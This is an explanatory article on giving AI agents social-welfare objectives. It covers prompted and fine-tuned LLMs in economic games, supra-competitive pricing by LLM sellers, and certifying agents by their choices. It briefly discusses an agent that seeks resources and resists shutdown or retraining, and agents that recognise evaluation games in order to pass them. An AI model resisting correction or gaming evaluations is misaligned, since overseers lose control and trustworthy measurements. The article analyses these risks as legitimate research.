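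Morri and colleagues' agent uses a negative weight by design. In their prisoner's dilemma, the negative weight made little difference, since a merely selfish agent would also punish by defecting. They also tested the agent in a small version of Cleanup, where agents can zap each other out of the game for five rounds.

| Playing against a self-interested learner | Total reward | Attempted zaps during training |
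|---|---|---|
| Agent that only cooperates | 18 | 31,000 |
| Agent that also punishes | 16 | 60,000 |

Both totals were higher than the 14 that two self-interested learners achieved. With only five runs, the difference between 18 and 16 could easily be due to chance. Punishment led the co-player to clean somewhat more, but zapping also removes a worker the group needs.

A designer can rule out spite by setting f to 0 and never letting a weight fall below zero. The agent can still stop cooperating, which is all that deep tit-for-tat does when it punishes. Ruling out spite loses some deterrence in games where a selfish response barely hurts an offender. It is unclear how much, because Morri and colleagues didn't compare their punishing policy with a merely selfish one. The ban seems a sensible default, because people in the experiments made little use of active punishment and a mistaken judgement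 could easily trigger it.

### Whose standard of fairness

Demerits also depend on the assumption that everyone measures social welfare in the same way. Suppose an agent that cares only about total welfare (λ = 1 and δ = 0) divides computing time between itself and another agent. It can take 10 and leave 2, or take 5 and leave 4. It chooses the first split because the total is 12 instead of 9, and it would choose the same split if the other agent got the 10. An observer with δ = 1 can explain that choice only if g is at most 5/7. If the standard is 0.8, the observer assigns the agent a demerit of about 0.09 or more, even though the agent gave its own payoff no special weight.

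One possible remedy is based on Stastny and colleagues' flexible agents, which accept several welfare functions. An observer could calculate the demerit under each value of δ that it considers reasonable and use the lowest. The agent in the example would then have no demerit. But a selfish agent would also take the 10, and the observer could not tell the two apart until the agent faced a choice in which the higher total went to someone else.

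## Giving these objectives to language-model agents

Unlike the agents described so far, a language model has no explicit utility function that a designer can edit. Its developers train it to predict text and then adjust it with feedback on its answers, so any concern it has for others is spread across billions of parameters. A designer can describe an objective in the prompt or train the model towards it. Either way, the main check is to observe the model's choices and work out which weights in a utility function would explain them.

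### Instructions in the prompt

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave six of Charness and Rabin's two-person division games to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek. Each model played every game 100 times without instructions and 100 times under each of three instructions, which were to care only about fairness between the players, only about the total payoff, or only about its own payoff.

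Without instructions, Llama leaned towards selfish choices and the other three towards the higher total. None of them chose much like the human participants, although the original paper is almost certainly in their training data. When given an instruction, all four followed it almost perfectly.

The main exceptions came in the game where the chooser can keep a split of 200 and 800 or leave both players with nothing. A model instructed only to equalize payoffs should leave both with nothing, but DeepSeek and Llama did not. A maximin instruction would require keeping the split. In the other five games, maximin never contradicts the equality instruction, so those games can barely distinguish a model that reduces the gap between players from one that raises the lowest payoff. Horton and colleagues did not try a maximin instruction.

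They then found the mixture of the three types that best reproduced the human choices. For each model, the best mixture was 51% to 56% self-interested and 37% to 49% focused on the total. Only GPT-4o's mixture included any equality-minded agents, at 10%. On Charness and Rabin's two-stage games, which were not used in the fitting, the mixtures had a mean squared error of 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without instructions. This is a large improvement, but the predictions were still typically off by about 31 percentage points.

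Fitting instructions to data can also produce agents that work in only one game. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) imagine people who offer a stranger between $6 and $9 out of $20. A model told to pick a random number in that range would match their offers perfectly, but the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. The instruction "self-interested but fair" could apply in both cases. Manning and Horton therefore take candidate instructions from a theory, fit them on one game and test them on others.

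In the largest test, 4,500 people played 1,500 games drawn at random from a set of 883,320 new ones. The fitted agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the moves people made as GPT-4o did without instructions. The fitted agents' instructions described how many steps ahead a player reasons, so the result supports the method but provides no evidence about λ or δ.

Prompts have had less effect when a model faces an opponent. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o either to be purely self-interested or to balance self-interest with a moral rule. The model cooperated at high rates under both instructions and did not adjust to the payoffs as either preference would require. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral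 context, and they often failed to act on it, especially when doing so would lower their own payoffs.

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) warns that many studies of models in division games overlook the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour, and ignore how much small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the results.

A developer with access to a model's internals can also adjust its generosity by adding a "steering vector", a pattern of numbers, to its internal activity while it runs. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) derives such a vector from a division game. Adding it made the model give more in public goods and trust games as well, and subtracting it made the model give less. But the vector adjusts only generosity, while Charness and Rabin's formula also requires deciding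 how to weigh the total payoff against the minimum.

### What GPT-4o's choices imply

Lu and colleagues measured GPT-4o's preferences by having it play sequential prisoner's dilemmas, in which the second player sees the first player's move, along with trust games and ultimatum games. Each type of game had six sets of payoffs, and GPT-4o played each set in 50 separate sessions. An earlier experiment with 112 people had used the same games.

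They fitted Fehr and Schmidt's two parameters, plus a weight κ on a moral rule described below. They estimated GPT-4o's dislike of being ahead at 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people, and its dislike of being behind at 0.04, compared with 0.16. A summary of the same experiment by three members of the team, Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, gives 0.67 and 0.18 instead and does not explain the difference. In both versions, GPT-4o dislikes being ahead far more than people do. Its dislike of being behind is weaker than people's in the first version and about the same in the second.

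The paper's figures correspond to a weight on the co-player's payoff of ρ = 0.61 when GPT-4o is ahead and σ = −0.04 when it is behind. In Charness and Rabin's formula, these weights are close to δ = 1 and λ = 0.6, which describe an agent that protects the minimum payoff and ignores the total. GPT-4o's play in one of the dilemmas fits this reading well. Mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while exploiting a cooperator gave the exploiter 90 and the cooperator 10. GPT-4o returned cooperation 90% of the time, even though exploitation had the higher total.

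A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o cooperates with cooperators whatever the payoffs. Across the six dilemmas, it returned cooperation 90% to 100% of the time, while the human rate ranged from 15% to 50% depending on the payoffs. It cooperated as first mover 97% of the time but predicted that only 53% of others would do so. Lu and colleagues use the fitted parameters to summarise GPT-4o's behaviour and don't claim that it computes anything like them.

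The figures also do not hold for language models in general. In the same games, OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated, though they accepted offers in the ultimatum game. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the dislike of being ahead at 0.54 and the dislike of being behind at 0.45 for Google's Gemma. As with GPT-4o, this reverses the usual human order, but Gemma's dislike of being behind is far from zero.

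Some models' behaviour looks more like following a rule against unequal splits than weighing inequality against other goals. In *Outraged AI* (2025), four models could pay to punish unequal splits, and they did so more often than people did. They punished far more often when the split moved from 15 each to 16 and 14, and the rate stayed high as the split became more unequal. Cost deterred them less than it deterred people.

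Models also have attitudes to risk, which the three-part formula leaves out. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that every model it evaluated was risk averse, though the degree varied between developers. Risk aversion can undermine cooperation even when an agent's social preferences are right. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a self-interested agent needs to be 75% confident that its partner will cooperate before it does so itself. If the agent is risk averse and maximises the expected square root of its payoff, that threshold rises to 87%.

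### Kinder in tests than in games

The measurements above mostly assume that a model's choices reflect what it values, apart from some random noise, so a model that plans badly could look selfish. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate preferences and decision errors together, allowing for short-sighted planning, random slips and a habit of repeating the last move.

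The study tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model took fifteen choice tests that involve dividing money or paying for environmental benefits. Ten of these tests are established instruments. Each model also played three social dilemmas of one to five rounds: a public goods game, a game in which players contribute to avert a shared loss, and a game in which they harvest a shared resource. The model's partner was a script, and the prompt included the script's rule.

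Without the environmental term, their utility function is

U = m · [(1 − a) · own payoff + a · other's payoff] − e · (gap between the payoffs),

where a is the other player's share of the weight on payoffs. For two players, the minimum equals half the total minus half the gap. Charness and Rabin's utility is therefore a special case of this function, and the results can be translated into λ and δ.

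In the tests, all three models weighted the two payoffs about equally and the gap hardly at all, which corresponds to λ near 1 and δ near 0. In all three games, a was close to 0, and so was λ. The same model that divided money like an impartial utilitarian played as if only its own payoff counted. The difference persisted in the last round of each game, when there was nothing left to plan, so short-sightedness cannot fully explain it. (A partner described as a fixed rule may also invite less concern than a person would, which the experiment did not test.)

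Abels and colleagues then told the models what to value, using 24 profiles written in ordinary language. The models followed extreme instructions more closely than intermediate ones. When told to care only about their own payoff, they played as if a were 0.05 on average, and when told to care only about the partner's, as if it were 0.93. Profiles that called for a weight m of 1/3 or 1/2 on payoffs produced average weights of 0.47 and 0.48.

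That is a problem for anyone who wants moderate values of λ and δ. If m and e add up to 1, an agent with λ = δ = 0.5 has an a of 0.3 and an e of 0.09. Wording that does not separate a third from a half is unlikely to produce such values. None of the 24 profiles described a maximin agent, which needs an a of 0.5 and an e half as large as m. The nearest profile set e equal to m, so it described an agent that would throw away some of its own payoff whenever it was ahead.

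### Training on examples from a utility function

Since persona prompts had little effect on how GPT-4o responded to payoffs, Lu and colleagues trained two versions of it, each on 400 examples. Each example pairs the payoffs of a sequential prisoner's dilemma with a worked solution that ends in the best strategy under the target utility function. For 80% of the examples, they used only payoffs for which this strategy differed from the best strategies of other types of agent, such as altruistic or inequity-averse ones.

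One version maximises its own expected payoff. The other, called *homo moralis*, gives equal weight to its own expected payoff and to the payoff it would get if its co-player followed the same strategy. The second payoff is meant to capture Kant's idea of acting only on rules that everyone could follow. In the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this second payoff is 3 if the agent cooperates and 1 if it defects. If the agent cannot randomise between moves, it cooperates unless it is certain that its co-player will cooperate, in which case it is indifferent.

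This calculation doesn't include the co-player's payoff, so a Kantian agent can cooperate without any concern for others. Lu and colleagues' experiment therefore tests whether training can install a utility function, but not whether it can install a social-welfare objective.

| | Dislike of being behind | Dislike of being ahead | Kantian weight κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
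| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Self-interested version | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| *Target for the self-interested version* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kantian version | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| *Target for the Kantian version* | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Most estimates moved towards their targets, but both versions kept much of GPT-4o's aversion to being ahead. Their behaviour clearly changed. When moving second, the self-interested version never cooperated, while the Kantian version cooperated 89% of the time after the first mover cooperated and 6% of the time after the first mover defected. The self-interested version still cooperated every time it moved first, although this was a mistake given the beliefs it stated. Lu and colleagues suspect that too many of its training examples had cooperation as the right first move.

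The training also affected behaviour outside these games. Chen and colleagues report that the Kantian version's score for resisting jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into answering harmful requests) rose from 0.22 to 0.84.

### Two sellers and no customers

Lu and colleagues also had pairs of agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds, with three runs for each pair and prompt. In one prompt, they told the agents to protect long-run profit. In the other, they encouraged the agents to explore and pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. In this market, self-interested sellers who meet once would each charge 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.93.

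| Pair | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, exploration prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained GPT-4o agents | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two self-interested versions | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two Kantian versions | 1.64 | 1.44 |

(Chen and colleagues' summary has the self-interested pair settling at the monopoly price, but in the paper's results it got a little more than halfway there.)

The Kantian pair charged the least. Lu and colleagues consider its low prices consistent with Kantian preferences, but their formula implies higher prices. It gives weight to what a seller would earn if its rival charged the same price, and that profit is highest at the monopoly price. With half the weight on that profit, two sellers in this market would settle at about 1.71, well above the competitive price. The trained pair charged less than 1.71 under both prompts, and under the exploration prompt it charged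 less than selfish sellers would. Something other than the utility function must have lowered its prices, perhaps an association in GPT-4o between moral language and fair dealing.

Charness–Rabin sellers would have the same problem. If each seller has λ = 0.5 and δ = 0 and counts only the two firms' payoffs, the equilibrium price is again 1.71. At λ = 1, it is the monopoly price. Sellers who care about each other's payoffs have a reason to collude, so a designer who wants low prices has to include the customers' payoffs as well.

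### Training with moral rewards

Lu and colleagues built on 2024 work by Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi, who trained a language model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma using reinforcement learning rather than worked examples. They used explicit moral rewards instead of ratings from human judges. One reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, which is Charness and Rabin's formula with λ = 1 and δ = 0. Another penalised the model for defecting against a co-player that had just cooperated. The training could undo a previously learned selfish strategy, and some of what the model learned carried over to other simple games.

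An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about moral dilemmas according to a chosen ethical theory. They scored how closely its answers to new dilemmas matched utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based reasoning, with the three scores adding up to 1. Training towards utilitarianism raised the utilitarian score by 0.76. Training towards duty raised the duty-based score by 0.45, to 0.66, and virtue ethics was harder to train.

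No published experiment appears to have trained a language model, alone or with other models, to maximize either the lowest payoff in a game or the full three-part utility. Chen and colleagues list maximin among the utilities that could generate training examples but did not try it. The closest precedent is MaxMin-RLHF, by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), which trains a model to satisfy whichever group of human raters it satisfies least. Those groups evaluate the model's answers, so the method does not address how the model should treat other players in a game.

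Lu and colleagues' method could be adapted to fill this gap, because it needs only a formula that picks the best move. Their dilemma with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10 would make a good example. A self-interested agent defects against a cooperator. So does an agent that cares only about the total payoff, because the total is 100 if it defects and 90 if it cooperates. An agent with λ = 0.8 and δ = 0.5 cooperates, because its utility is 63 if it cooperates and 62 if it defects. With the same λ, it would defect if δ were below 0.47. Training a model on examples from both sides of such thresholds could teach it a particular δ, and new examples could test whether it had learned that value.

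### Should assistants have prosocial drives?

Whether developers should build such objectives into general-purpose assistants is disputed. The research organisation Forethought made a case for prosocial drives in 2026.

One argument for giving agents these objectives is that loyalty to the user and a list of forbidden requests leave gaps. An assistant that serves its user and breaks no rule can still harm everyone else, as the untrained pricing agents did when a prompt stressed profit. Chen and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading systems together caused a market collapse that nobody had programmed. An agent that gave some weight to the people affected would have a reason to hold back in cases that no rule covers.

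Opponents worry that an agent that wants total welfare to be high would have a use for money, computing power and influence, since these help with almost any goal about the state of the world. It may also have a reason to resist shutdown or retraining if it expects its replacement to care less about welfare. A small λ does not protect the agent's own user when the group is large, because many tiny gains to strangers can outweigh a heavy loss to the user. An error in forecasting those gains could lead the agent to justify almost any action.

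One reply is that the agent could weigh the interests only of people its assigned task affects, and only when choosing how to do that task. The grid-world agent that returned the factory key on its way out was considerate in this sense. Developers can also rank human control above welfare, so that the agent accepts shutdown regardless of what it expects to happen afterward.

It is harder to be sure that training produces this limited concern. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on prisoner's dilemmas, yet its resistance to jailbreaks and the prices it set also changed, and the formula did not predict how the prices would change. Those side effects were mostly welcome. But Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models to write insecure code made them behave worse in unrelated areas. A drive meant for one setting may therefore change behavior in others in ways that nobody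 intended.

The other main objection is that an agent cannot fully serve its user while caring about everyone else. The severity of this conflict depends on δ. When an agent haggles over a price for a client, the seller loses whatever the client saves, so the total stays the same. With δ = 0 and any λ below 1, the agent therefore still prefers the better price for its client. With λ = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, however, if the client were better off than the seller, the seller's payoff would have a weight of 0.8 and the client's only 0.6. The agent would then prefer to give the client's money to the seller, and few clients would hire an agent that did this.

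Concern for total welfare restrains an agent mainly when its client would gain by reducing that total. With λ = 0.5 and δ = 0, the agent refuses to gain 1 for the client if others would lose more than 2. Defenders of this objective can compare the restraint to the limits that law and professional ethics already put on human agents, such as lawyers, who may not lie in court for a client. But clients who can choose their agent have a reason to pick one without this restraint, so developers who add it may lose business unless their competitors do the same.

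For an agent that acts for a client, a modest weight on total welfare is easier to defend than a large weight on the welfare of the worst-off party. A public service that allocates help among its users has no single client, so the objection that an agent owes its client loyalty hardly applies.

### Certifying agents by their choices

Chen and colleagues propose that an independent evaluator measure an agent's preferences before a company deploys it. The evaluator would have the agent play economic games with varied payoffs and roles, estimate its utility function, and check whether the estimate predicts its behaviour in simulations of the intended setting. The company would not have to reveal its code or training data. A certificate would cover one combination of model, system prompt, tools and area of use, and would lapse if any of these changed.

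Different uses would require different profiles. A pricing agent might have to stay near competitive prices, while an agent that allocates benefits might have to treat people the same regardless of identity. If an agent caused harm after its company had passed, a court would presume that the company had not been negligent, but could hear evidence to the contrary. A stricter version would require developers of high-impact systems to buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand certificates.

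A company could try to cheat by having its agent recognise the standard games and play them fairly. Chen and colleagues propose drawing payoffs and descriptions from a very large set so that the agent cannot memorise the answers. They also note that an agent that plays fair whatever the payoffs reveals that it is cheating, since someone with real preferences would respond to the stakes.

An evaluator who used only one-shot choice tests would have judged all three of Abels and colleagues' models highly considerate, and would have been wrong about how they play. Weights estimated from one game were a better guide. Combined with the estimated decision errors, they usually predicted choices in another game at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly. But the partners in those games followed disclosed rules, whereas an agent in a real market would have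 to guess what its rivals will do.

The estimates may also be too uncertain to support a pass mark. If a regulator required a model's dislike of being behind to measure below 0.1, GPT-4o would pass using the 0.04 in Lu and colleagues' paper but fail using the 0.18 in Chen and colleagues' summary of the same experiment.
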